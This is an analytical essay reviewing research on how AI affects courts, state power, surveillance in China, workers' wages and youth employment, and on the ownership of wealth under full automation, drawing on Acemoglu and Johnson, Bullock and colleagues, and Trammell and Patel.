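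AI may not be the only reason more people are representing themselves in court. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found signs of AI drafting in a net 13.9% of the complaints that these people wrote without a court form in two large categories of case. Yet if people had kept representing themselves at the old rate, there would be about a third fewer such lawsuits. Either many people use AI in ways a detector misses, such as asking for advice and then writing the complaint themselves, or something else is also bringing them to court.

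Cohen-Sasson found that average quarterly court filings rose by only 2.9% after ChatGPT's release, because lawyers filed slightly fewer cases. The extra burden on courts comes more from the amount of paperwork. Shah and Levy counted the docket entries, such as motions, responses and orders, that self-represented cases generate in their first 180 days. By mid-2025 the total per court was 158% above the earlier average, and it had grown faster than the number of these cases. In Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, a Washington state judge says that people who used to file one or two motions "can file 10 motions in 20 minutes".

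Thubron's *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits* describes a Minnesota man who sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a judge. The court dismissed his first, handwritten complaint in less than a month. Three months later he came back with a neatly typed complaint and 50 more filings, which he had prepared with ChatGPT and Claude. Court staff had to process every one before the judge dismissed the case again.

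AI is also being used in state courts, which handle most American lawsuits. Stanford researchers found signs of it in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection cases, in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026).

People filing these lawsuits don't seem to gain much. Judges dismissed 61.1% of the complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged as AI-drafted, compared with 53.6% of similar ones, and the flagged complaints won no more often. Some of the flagged complaints may still come from people with good claims who could not have filed without help.

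Hammond was right that AI would put pressure on the courts. But people who go to court without lawyers are still relying on the state to settle their disputes, and more of them are doing so than ever. Overload may eventually drive people with money into private arbitration, as Hammond expects. However, the number of cases with lawyers has fallen by only about 3%, and Cohen-Sasson found that in one of the largest categories the decline began before ChatGPT.

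Government agencies faced floods of text even before chatbots. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments the Federal Communications Commission received in 2017 on internet regulation were fake. The commission went ahead with its decision anyway. An agency can protect itself by paying less attention to what people send, but then honest comments have less influence too.

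### Perfect enforcement

AI could also make a government too effective at enforcing existing laws. Bullock and colleagues, who include Hammond, give the example of the rolling stop, in which a driver slows down at an empty junction without quite stopping. This is illegal, but the police usually ignore it. In 2022 Tesla had to recall its self-driving software because it did the same thing. Bullock and colleagues write that the software had learned the habit from human drivers, though Tesla had programmed it as an option. Either way, the regulator could apply the rule to every car at once, which it could never do with human drivers.

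Legislators write many laws on the assumption that officials will overlook minor violations. If cameras and AI catch every violation, the law becomes harsher without anyone voting to change it. The law may also become harder to reform. Sex between men was illegal in England until 1967, and perfect enforcement would have put far more men in prison and made campaigning for repeal much riskier.

But discretion lets officials be lenient with people they like and strict with everyone else. Bullock and colleagues also suggest that automatic enforcement would expose badly written laws and push legislators to fix them. That would require legislators to act quickly, and Hammond assumes in his third essay that Congress won't do so.

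### The narrow corridor at three levels

Bullock and colleagues think AI could push a country out of Acemoglu and Robinson's narrow corridor, towards either an absent state or a despotic one. In *The Narrow Path*, a Center for Humane Technology interview, Hammond says AI is strengthening the state and society at the same time.

Bullock and colleagues look at AI inside government at three levels:

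| Level | Possible benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Micro: single decisions and tasks | Faster, cheaper and more consistent decisions | Nobody can explain a decision or take responsibility for it |
| Meso: how agencies organise their work | Agencies share information and coordinate better | A few people control what a whole agency does |
| Macro: how citizens set the government's goals | Citizens can express their wishes more often and in more detail | Inaccurate or manipulated AI systems misrepresent them |

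At the micro level, they argue that better AI could be fairer than the crude software governments use now. The US tax agency automatically starts audits of people who claim a tax credit for low-paid workers, partly because their returns are simple enough for a basic program to check. As a result, it audits these people, especially Black single mothers, at a high rate. More capable AI could allow for harmless mistakes and also check the complicated returns of the rich. This is roughly the opposite of Hammond's 2023 scenario, in which AI accountants defeat the tax agency. Which is right depends on whether the agency or the accountants have better AI.

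The meso level matters most for concentration of power. In a traditional agency, thousands of officials interpret the rules, and some may refuse to carry out an abusive order. If one AI system makes all the decisions, whoever controls the system can change them all at once. Bullock and colleagues think this centralisation of control may be the most important danger that earlier research on AI in government has identified.

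They propose using privacy technology to let people prove one fact without revealing others, for example that they are over 18 without giving their date of birth. They also propose research into how AI systems reach their decisions, which would make officials' use of them easier to check. They say humans should keep overseeing the work, and governments should rehearse possible failures and try new arrangements on a small scale first.

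These measures are sensible for a government that wants to stay in the corridor, but they would do much less to restrain one that doesn't, since it could decline to adopt them. Human oversight may also be weak, because an official who has to approve a thousand AI recommendations a day has little time to question any of them. Hammond says in the *Narrow Path* interview that some kind of surveillance state is probably inevitable, and that the open question is how to limit and govern it.

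### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Some of the best evidence that AI can strengthen a state comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) investigated whether local governments buy facial-recognition AI in response to unrest, and whether it works. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports and matched them with almost three million government contracts. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

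Beraja and colleagues first followed each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Some places might have bought more AI anyway, for example because they were growing quickly. They therefore repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather and from whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Weather affects whether people protest but shouldn't have much direct effect on what the police buy. The estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

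The study tested whether AI suppresses unrest by looking at what happened when the weather favoured unrest. Such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest where the police had one standard deviation more AI. AI and high-resolution cameras together cut the effect by half, while cameras alone didn't suppress unrest. AI belonging to hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference either, so the results probably aren't just due to modern, well-run places having less unrest.

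Police departments also hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and more of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a modest example of machines replacing people who might have refused an order.

The AI companies benefited as well. Within two years of its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of almost 50%, and many of these were for commercial customers. Such companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys surveillance can therefore strengthen its AI industry, which can then sell it better surveillance.

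The results call for caution because the weather varied by chance but the amount of AI didn't, so places with more AI may have differed in ways the tests missed. The one-quarter estimate is also imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Chinese censors may have kept some unrest out of the news, although Beraja and colleagues got similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. China was already outside the corridor, so the study shows AI helping an authoritarian government keep control but doesn't show it turning a democracy into a dictatorship.

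### How quickly governments adopt AI

The obvious objection to Hammond's prediction is that governments can use AI too. They can also adopt it quickly, as the Chinese police departments did when they bought more AI within about three months of unrest.

Other parts of government have been much slower. Bullock and colleagues describe a trial in which an AI system identified fraudulent firms for a tax department. Inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the department had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings and responded late and inconsistently. In 2023 the US government listed more than 1,000 uses of AI across its agencies, most of which processed data or helped officials make decisions. The list included no AI agents that carry out varied work on their own, though it predates today's much more capable agents.

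Courts find it especially hard to adapt. Shah and Levy contrast them with the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, which temporarily closed to submissions in February 2023 because of a flood of AI-written stories. Federal courts generally can't refuse to hear cases, and only Congress can add permanent judgeships. Law360 reports that judges and court staff have begun to try AI on debt collection cases and tedious tasks, but that they say it can't replace human judgment. Sherman reports in *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management* that federal judges are urging courts to change how they manage cases instead of making it harder for people without lawyers to file.

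Governments may therefore adopt AI fastest where it helps them control people and slowest where the law requires care. A country could then leave the corridor on both sides at once. For example, its police might be able to recognise every face at a protest while its courts are too overloaded to hear the protesters' complaints.

Hammond's preferred model is Estonia. In an interview with the research organisation Forethought, he discussed its "government-as-API", which lets other software connect directly to government services. AI agents could then deal with the state as easily as with a private company, so people would have less reason to bypass it. But Estonia has only about 1.3 million people, and it began building its digital government in the 1990s, soon after independence, when it had few old systems to replace.

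## Acemoglu and Johnson: who decides what technology is used for

Daron Acemoglu, the economist who helped devise the narrow corridor, and Simon Johnson, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, are mainly concerned with who chooses what AI does. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue that new technology has often enriched a few people while most workers gained little, and that workers did well only when they had enough power to claim a share. They shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson.

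### The productivity bandwagon

Acemoglu and Johnson argue against the "productivity bandwagon", their name for the belief that technology lets each worker produce more, so firms want more workers and raise wages to get them. On this view, some people lose their jobs along the way, but everybody gains eventually. In an interview with Kaushik Viswanath, *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People*, Johnson objects to the word "eventually" because, by his count, those gains took about 120 years to arrive in Britain, from the 1720s to the 1840s.

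The bandwagon can fail because average output per worker can rise without giving employers a reason to hire. Employers decide based on how much one more worker would add, which economists call marginal productivity. Suppose ten people in a warehouse ship 1,000 parcels a day, and then robots let two people ship the same number. Average output per worker has risen from 100 parcels a day to 500, but a third person might add nothing, in which case the owner has no reason to hire one.

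Acemoglu and Johnson (2023), in *Rebalancing AI*, say the surest way to make an extra worker more valuable is to create new tasks. Henry Ford automated much of car making from the 1910s, but his assembly lines also needed designers, machine operators and clerks. Automation alone can also help workers if it cuts costs so much that the industry or its suppliers expand. When the savings are small, it does little for workers, and Acemoglu and Johnson call it "so-so automation". Their example is the self-checkout till, which mostly moves a cashier's work to the customer.

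Acemoglu and Johnson's second condition is that workers have enough power to bargain. Workers who have no union, no vote and no better job to go to may become more valuable without getting a rise, because their employer can keep the whole gain.

### A model of tasks

The theory comes from Acemoglu's work with the economist Pascual Restrepo, which Acemoglu and Johnson (2022) summarise in a lecture also called *Power and Progress*. They treat production as a set of tasks, each done by a worker or a machine. They use "displacement" for automation moving tasks from workers to machines, and "reinstatement" for new tasks that only people can do bringing labour back into production. Total wages equal output multiplied by labour's share of income.

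In the simplest version, the economy spends the same amount on every task, so labour's share is just the share of tasks that workers do. Here is an example with ten tasks and a fixed number of workers:

| Situation | Output | Tasks done by workers | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 7 of 10 | 70 |
| Machines take one task and output rises 5% | 105 | 6 of 10 | 63 |
| Machines take one task and output rises 25% | 125 | 6 of 10 | 75 |
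| After the 5% case, a new human task replaces an old machine task and output rises another 5% | 110.25 | 7 of 10 | 77.2 |

The second row shows so-so automation. The economy has grown, but the average worker earns 10% less. Output would have to rise by about 17% for workers to break even. The last row shows that a new task can more than make up the loss.

Acemoglu and Johnson estimate that displacement in the United States was much faster between 1987 and 2017 than in the previous 40 years, and reinstatement much slower. They also cite work by Acemoglu and Restrepo that attributes 50% to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure between 1980 and 2016 to automation. The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Book review*, thinks this reasoning can become circular, because one can always explain stagnant wages by saying that automation must have outweighed new tasks. The lecture partly addresses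 this objection by comparing the estimates with separate measures of automation and new work.

Smith also disputes the evidence on robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that American areas with more exposure to industrial robots lost jobs and pay, but Smith lists six studies, from countries including Canada, Spain and Japan, in which robots or similar technologies were associated with higher employment. One objection is that a firm that buys robots may grow by taking customers from rivals, so its hiring can hide job losses at those rivals. This objection doesn't apply to all six studies, because at least one looked at whole local labour markets.

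### Medieval farmers and cotton weavers

Medieval farmers gained better ploughs and crop rotation, much better mills, and more horses. Yet English peasants were no wealthier in 1300 than in 1100, and life expectancy stayed around 25 years, according to MIT News' *An AI challenge only humans can solve* (2023). Acemoglu and Johnson think a small elite took nearly all the gains. Johnson calls the cathedrals of the period symbols of "despair and expropriation".

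Paul Seabright, an economist who reviewed the book for the TLS (2023), objects that peasants' real wages in western Europe rose substantially after the Black Death. They fell again more than a century later because the population grew, not because elites had restored feudalism. Population may also explain part of the earlier stagnation, since England had roughly twice as many people in 1300 as in 1100. But the plague fits Acemoglu and Johnson's point about bargaining power quite well, because it made workers scarce. Parliament tried to hold down wages in 1351, with limited success because peasants could find another employer.

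The evidence from the British cotton industry is much more detailed. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and just 300 by about 1795. Cheap yarn created a boom for the handloom weavers who turned it into cloth at home. Higher productivity was increasing demand for workers, and in 1819 the economist David Ricardo assured Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour.

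By then, factories had begun to automate weaving too:

| British cotton industry | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weaver's weekly pay | 240 old pence | 99 old pence |
| Factory worker's weekly pay | 121 old pence | 124 old pence |
| Number of handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Number of factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |

A weaver's weekly income could buy an average of 281 pounds of basic foods around 1800, but only 103 pounds about 20 years later. Many weavers hated the idea of factory discipline, and the factories were growing too slowly to employ most of them anyway. Weavers also had very little political power. Fewer than 10% of men could vote before 1832, and the government stopped workers from bargaining collectively. In August 1819 the authorities used force to break up a demonstration for political reform by perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester, which became known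 as the Peterloo Massacre. Ricardo changed his mind about machinery within two years of the massacre.

Acemoglu and Johnson think both of their conditions finally held in the second half of the nineteenth century. Railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work, more men got the vote, and unions gained legal recognition in 1871.

However, the power loom probably doesn't explain the whole collapse in weavers' pay. In 1813 Britain had only 2,400 power looms and about 212,000 handloom weavers. Yet average pay in the cotton industry fell from 200 pence a week in 1806 to 150 in 1815, while factory wages hardly changed, so weavers must have lost a lot of income before they faced many machines. Weaving was easy to learn and people kept joining the trade, which would have pushed down pay even without power looms.

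Critics also question whether British workers in general did so badly. Smith cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who estimates that real wages rose by about 12% between 1770 and 1820 and output per worker by about 16%. If so, wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did. The Cato Institute's review cites the historian Emma Griffin, who argues that steady industrial jobs were feeding ordinary families quite early. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that the national picture depends on the price index used, but say nobody can dispute the collapse in weaving.

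Smith adds that wages soared in China and incomes tripled in Bangladesh while both countries used descendants of the same textile machines. One likely reason is that their factories drew people off poor farms and sold clothes worldwide, whereas British looms competed with skilled weavers. This supports Acemoglu and Johnson's view that a technology's effects depend on its setting, and it also makes it harder to classify technologies as good or bad for workers.

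### The power to persuade

Acemoglu and Johnson think powerful people often get their way by convincing others that their plans serve the common good. One example is Ferdinand de Lesseps, the French developer of the Suez Canal, who persuaded investors to pay for a canal across Panama. The project failed after thousands of workers had died. Acemoglu and Johnson admit that luck strongly affects which ideas catch on.

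They believe AI developers now have this kind of influence. Many researchers see the field's goal as matching human abilities at as many tasks as possible, which leads them towards automation. Acemoglu and Johnson would prefer "machine usefulness", meaning tools that give people better information or let them do new things.

MIT News quotes Acemoglu and Johnson as saying that AI's current path is bad for the economy and democracy, and that the two problems "reinforce each other". Automation and workplace monitoring move income and bargaining power from workers to owners. Owners turn some of that income into political influence, a link Mordecai Kurz examines through monopoly profits. Social media companies collect personal data to sell advertising, and can spread misinformation as they compete for attention. Authoritarian governments use similar data to watch their critics. Citizens with less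 money and worse information then find it harder to demand a different kind of technology.

Beraja and colleagues' findings on Chinese police support the part about surveillance. The full loop is harder to demonstrate in a democracy, where voters who see misinformation can still elect people who want to regulate it.

Some critics think Acemoglu and Johnson's concept of power is too broad. They define power as "the ability of an individual or group to achieve explicit or implicit objectives". This definition covers both Lesseps's power over his investors and a slaveholder's power over the people he forced to pick cotton. The Cato Institute's reviewer objects that it blurs the difference between commands backed by force and free choices. Noahpinion adds that if power means getting what one wants, saying that someone won because of power explains nothing.

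These objections to the definition are sound, but the argument doesn't need it. Persuasion becomes a problem when the audience has few other sources of information, or when the people harmed by the resulting decisions have no say in them. Many of Lesseps's labourers had far less choice about risking their lives than his investors had about risking their money.

### Can anyone steer innovation?

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) use aircraft mechanics to illustrate the kind of AI they want to encourage. The United States has about 161,000 of these mechanics, with median pay of $79,000. One hypothetical tool guides people without training through repairs, so airlines no longer need to pay for expertise. Another helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, but it also lets beginners compete with veterans. A third teaches mechanics to maintain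 spacecraft, which hardly anyone knows how to do yet. They consider only the third kind, which creates new tasks, unambiguously good for workers. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that didn't exist in 1940.

They want governments to fund research on such tools, hire more AI experts, and give workers a voice in how firms use AI. They also want to change the US tax code because it taxes firms more heavily for hiring people than for buying equipment or software.

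Smith doubts that anyone can steer innovation like this. He found no case in *Power and Progress* of a government or union making a company choose a different technology to benefit its workers. American unions in the 1960s won training for their members, but on machines that companies had already chosen. In the Viswanath interview, Acemoglu says unions also negotiated better tasks for the people who operated those machines. The unions thus influenced how companies used a technology, which may be easier than influencing what inventors make.

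Acemoglu and Johnson's best example of changing the direction of research is renewable energy. Governments spent heavily on it, and solar power became cheap. But officials can measure a power station's emissions directly, and Acemoglu and Johnson concede that a digital technology's effect on wages is much harder to determine.

Seabright explains that almost every technology complements some people's skills and replaces others', and that the balance is hard to predict. Some AI experts once advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, but demand for them then rose.

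In *Economists Being Economists*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Daniel Sarewitz makes a broader complaint about the word "choice". He argues that saying history could have gone differently is a truism unless one explains who could have chosen otherwise and how. In his view, the real problem is that companies have far more power than workers, and firms adopt worker-friendly technology when they have no alternative. Acemoglu and Johnson could accept most of this, since worker power is one of their own conditions. But his argument suggests that strengthening workers' bargaining position should come before picking technologies.

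Governments can change what firms find profitable without predicting the effects of each invention. Taxing labour and machines equally, for example, would reduce the tax incentive to automate. Smith himself favours wage subsidies funded by taxes on capital income, which would work in a similar way, so the two sides are closer on policy than they seem from their arguments.

In *wtf is pro worker ai*, the economist Joshua Gans asks what would justify government involvement at all. He points out that education also makes skills less scarce and exposes experts to competition, but nobody calls it bad for workers. He wants to know what the market is getting wrong. Acemoglu and colleagues blame poor incentives, an ideology that favours automation, and an industry's tendency to keep going in the direction it started. They also say a technology can be worthwhile even if it fails their test. A more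 specific answer to Gans is that a firm counts the wages it saves but not the lost value of its workers' skills, or the damage to a town that depended on their pay. That is a reason for governments to act, though they could also do so by retraining or compensating people.

Gans argued in an earlier reply, *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, that AI wasn't so-so, because coding tools were already making programmers up to 50% more productive. He has turned out to be right. Acemoglu and Johnson wrote in 2023 that AI couldn't perform essential tasks involving social interaction, adaptation, flexibility and communication, but AI systems now raise more money than professional canvassers and complete long software projects.

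But better AI isn't necessarily better for workers. In the example above, a large rise in output made up for the loss of one task. If machines took over five of the workers' seven tasks, output would have to rise from 100 to 350 to keep total wages at 70. Trammell and Patel consider what happens to incomes if machines take over every task.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The difference between automating work and assisting workers also shows up in payroll data. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to compare occupations with more and less exposure to AI, controlling for firm-wide shocks. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers held steady.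 The losses were mostly in occupations where AI automates work, and pay changed much less than employment.

The gap had grown to 19% in their August 2026 update. The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* (2026) reports that the number of young workers fell by about 11% in the most exposed 40% of jobs and grew by 10% in the rest. Firms were mainly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The update doesn't prove that AI was the cause. According to Newsit's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, the gap shrinks when the researchers allow for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used.

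Other countries show similar patterns. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that French firms had cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Fewer people were also leaving their jobs, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

In South Korea, the number of workers aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First*. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 94% of the losses, but the same industries gained 173,000 workers in their 50s. South Korea has fewer young people every year, which explains part of the overall fall but not why it was so concentrated in those industries. IBTimes UK also reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that US call-centre employment is 39%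 below its earlier trend.

Other studies have found no break. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a large US government household survey to study June, July and August 2026, when new graduates are searching for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who said they wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

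The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in July and August 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6% said they had got a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026).

These results are compatible because they measure different things. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is missing from the payroll count for programmers but isn't unemployed. Someone a firm never hired can't report losing that job to AI. According to IO+'s *AI's real labor impact* (2026), an Anthropic study from March 2026 found no systematic rise in unemployment in exposed jobs, but found that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 found work in them had fallen by roughly 14%.

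AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations without yet reducing employment overall. This looks different from what happened to the weavers, who kept working while their pay collapsed. Merchants paid weavers by the piece and could easily cut their rates, whereas a modern firm usually finds it easier to leave a post empty than to cut salaries. Job applicants also have little bargaining power. A union can demand training for its members, but an unhired graduate usually isn't a member.

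### Business adoption and the 2024 forecast

Census Bureau surveys find that only a minority of US businesses use AI, though the share is higher in the information sector. Surveys of people give higher numbers, including one cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which 46% of American adults used language models at work by mid-2025. The business figure is lower partly because it counts a small shop and a giant bank as one business each, and because employees can use AI without their firm adopting it. Far more employees use AI at work occasionally than daily, and occasional use is unlikely to change how many people a firm needs. Even in computing and mathematical jobs, actual use of language models covered only 33% of tasks, though the models could in theory do 94%, according to IO+'s account of the Anthropic study.

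Acemoglu expected the economic gains from AI to be small. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI could affect about 20% of US work tasks, that about 23% of these would be worth automating within ten years, and that doing so would cut their cost by about 14%. Multiplying these figures gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade. He then lowered this to less than 0.53%, because early experiments had tested AI on relatively easy tasks. Acemoglu and Johnson had noted in 2023 that Goldman Sachs predicted AI could add 1.5 percentage points to productivity growth every year.

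Several of Acemoglu's assumptions are now out of date. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and he was writing before AI agents could do a day of skilled work. He also left out AI's effects on science because he thought large advances were unlikely within ten years, but AI has since settled long-standing problems in mathematics. If half the exposed tasks were worth automating and the savings were twice as large, the same calculation would give a gain of nearly 3%.

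Businesses have changed more slowly than the technology. In McKinsey's surveys, only a minority of companies have reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit. Profits can understate the gains, though, because competition may force firms to pass their savings on to customers.

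## Trammell and Patel: who owns wealth when machines replace labour

Acemoglu and Johnson want to steer technology so that people keep valuable work. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) considers who would own what if machines could do all of that work anyway. It was written by Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers and historians. They argue that, unless governments redistributed wealth, nearly all of it would eventually belong to whoever was richest when machines replaced labour, or to their heirs.

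Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines are plentiful and can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, and might even earn a lot, but production would no longer require their labour. They don't predict when this will happen, but they cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose combined answers gave a 25% chance that machines could automate all human work by 2058, and a 50% chance by shortly after 2100. The researchers answered in 2023, before today's AI agents existed, so these dates may well be too late.

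### Piketty's spiral

The argument starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute a lot or a shock such as a major war destroys fortunes. Rich people save a larger share of their income than poor people and earn higher returns on what they save. If a fortune earns 5% a year and its owner reinvests most of that while the economy grows by 1.5%, the fortune grows faster than other people's wages.

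Many economists replied that returns fall as capital becomes plentiful, and Trammell and Patel agree that this was true in the past. A carpenter has only two hands, so a third hammer is less useful than the first two. If the rich keep accumulating hammers, each hammer earns less, while carpenters become scarcer relative to hammers and can charge more. Trammell and Patel also imagine a desert in which a few people own all the oases. If the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, they have much more water to sell but earn less from it, because the price falls faster than the quantity grows.

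Whether accumulating capital makes incomes more or less equal depends on how quickly additional capital becomes less useful. Economists call capital and labour gross complements if capital owners' share of income falls as capital accumulates, and gross substitutes if it rises. Piketty thought they had been substitutes for centuries, but Trammell and Patel think they have been complements and would become substitutes under full automation.

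### The arithmetic of substitution

Trammell and Patel make this argument in words, but a standard formula makes it exact:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The parameter a is the weight of capital in production, and r determines how easily capital and labour can replace each other. Economists usually express this ease of replacement as the elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1 − r). If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using about 20% more machines per worker, then s is 2.

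If firms pay for each machine and each worker what one more of them would add to output, the capital share is:

aK^r / (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)

Suppose a is 0.3, L stays at 1, and capital grows from 1 unit to 100:

| | Start (K = 1) | K = 100, s = 0.5 | K = 100, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 1.42 | 13.69 |
| Capital share | 30% | 0.4% | 81% |
| Owners' income | 0.30 | 0.006 | 11.10 |
| Wages | 0.70 | 1.42 | 2.59 |

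When s is 0.5, r is −1, so K^r falls to 0.01 and the capital share is 0.003/0.703, or about 0.4%. A hundred machines together then earn their owners about 2% of what a single machine used to earn. When s is 2, r is 0.5, so K^r rises to 10 and the capital share is 3/3.7, or about 81%. When s is exactly 1, the share stays at 30% however much capital there is.

Wages rise in both cases, and they rise more when machines are good substitutes. In this version of the argument, then, workers fall behind owners but don't get poorer. But the formula holds technology fixed. An invention that reduces the weight of labour in production can cut wages, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model when machines take over a task and output barely grows.

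### Labour as the bottleneck

The main evidence that s has been low is a 2019 review by Knoblach and colleagues, which Trammell and Patel cite. It gathered 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017, which showed quite consistently that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy.

The capital share in rich countries has stayed between about 20% and 40%, even though workers today use far more machinery than they did two centuries ago. Under the formula, that increase alone would be expected to make the share almost vanish, as in the middle column of the table. The usual explanation is that inventions have mostly made workers more productive, which has the same effect in the formula as adding workers. If L also rises from 1 to 100, the capital share stays at 30%. Trammell and Patel compare capital and labour to left and right shoes. People need both, so spending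 on each grows in proportion.

They also point out that inventors have mostly tried to save labour. Suppose an economy had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that could do the same jobs. Making the robots 1% better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% better, so inventors would concentrate on robots. Their focus on labour instead suggests that labour was the scarce input. And if machines could already multiply without workers, each advance in technology should have permanently raised the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been fairly steady.

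Piketty's evidence that capital and labour are substitutes rather than complements comes from mid-twentieth-century Britain and France. Both countries had less capital relative to output than before or since, and capital's share of income dipped. If capital and labour were complements, that share should have risen. But both countries also regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. The economist Matthew Rognlie found that the pattern reverses if one leaves out housing and properly accounts for depreciation and changing prices.

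The case about the past is therefore strong, but the case about the future is inferred from what full automation means. Once a robot can pick up the third hammer, extra hammers stay useful, and robots can build more robots. None of the 77 studies could have measured this, because they describe economies that needed people. Nearly full automation might have the opposite effect. Trammell and Patel accept that if people remained essential for some important goods, demand for their work would soar, and labour's share of income could even rise.

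### A capital share of 70% or 100%

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI might make it easy to substitute machines for labour, but he distinguishes between a capital share that rises and one that approaches 100%. For the share to approach 100%, capital has to grow forever relative to labour, and people add capital only while an extra machine earns enough to cover its wear and obsolescence, plus the return that persuades someone to save instead of spend.

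In the example with s = 2, if each period is a year, an extra unit of capital earns 30% at the start, 11% once there are 100 units, and never less than 9%. If machines lose 5% of their value each year and savers want a 3% return after that loss, savers need 8% in total, so they keep adding capital forever. If machines lose 10% a year instead, savers need 13% and stop at about 28 units, when owners of capital receive 69% of income.

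Albrecht expects AI equipment to lose value quickly, because next year's chips make this year's obsolete, and he considers 30% a year plausible. Trammell and Patel cite the same rate for graphics processors. But progress also makes new machines more productive. If the same capital and labour produced twice as much, the 9% floor in the example would become 18%, and capital would again grow without limit. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. Even the lower outcome, a capital share of 70%, would be far above the historical range.

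Noah Smith gives another reason why labour might keep some of its value, which betterthanrandom summarises in *Let them eat Nvidia chips*. He argues that AI could be better than people at everything and still leave work for them, because energy and computing power are limited and their owners would reserve them for the most profitable tasks. This is a good argument that people would have work, but not that the work would pay decently. An employer won't pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same job, and if machines become cheap enough, that could be less than the person spends on food.

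### Who owns the capital

A high capital share makes incomes unequal only if a few people own most of the capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They originally gave 0.83 for wealth, but corrected it in January 2026 after the bank UBS had taken down the report they relied on. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

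If all income came from capital and every kind of capital earned the same return, incomes would become as unequal as wealth, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.75. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Trammell and Patel expect an even less equal result, because rich and poor people own different things. Property makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and a modest house in Kansas City doesn't help anyone produce chips, robots or energy. They also don't think rising land values would help its owner much. The price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of what a buyer pays for is the building and the neighbours. They expect both to matter less in future. They may be too pessimistic about the value of neighbours, since people also want to live near friends and family, and might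 pay more to do so if they were much richer.

Company shares should gain much more from automation, and far fewer people own them. In 2023, the wealthiest 1% of American households held 54% of all household-owned public shares, the next 9% held 39%, and the poorest half held 1%. Even if ownership were equal within each group, the Gini coefficient for shares would be 0.9, and the true figure is probably well above that. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares, even indirectly. Ownership of private companies, including most AI start-ups, is even more unequal.

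### Saving and returns

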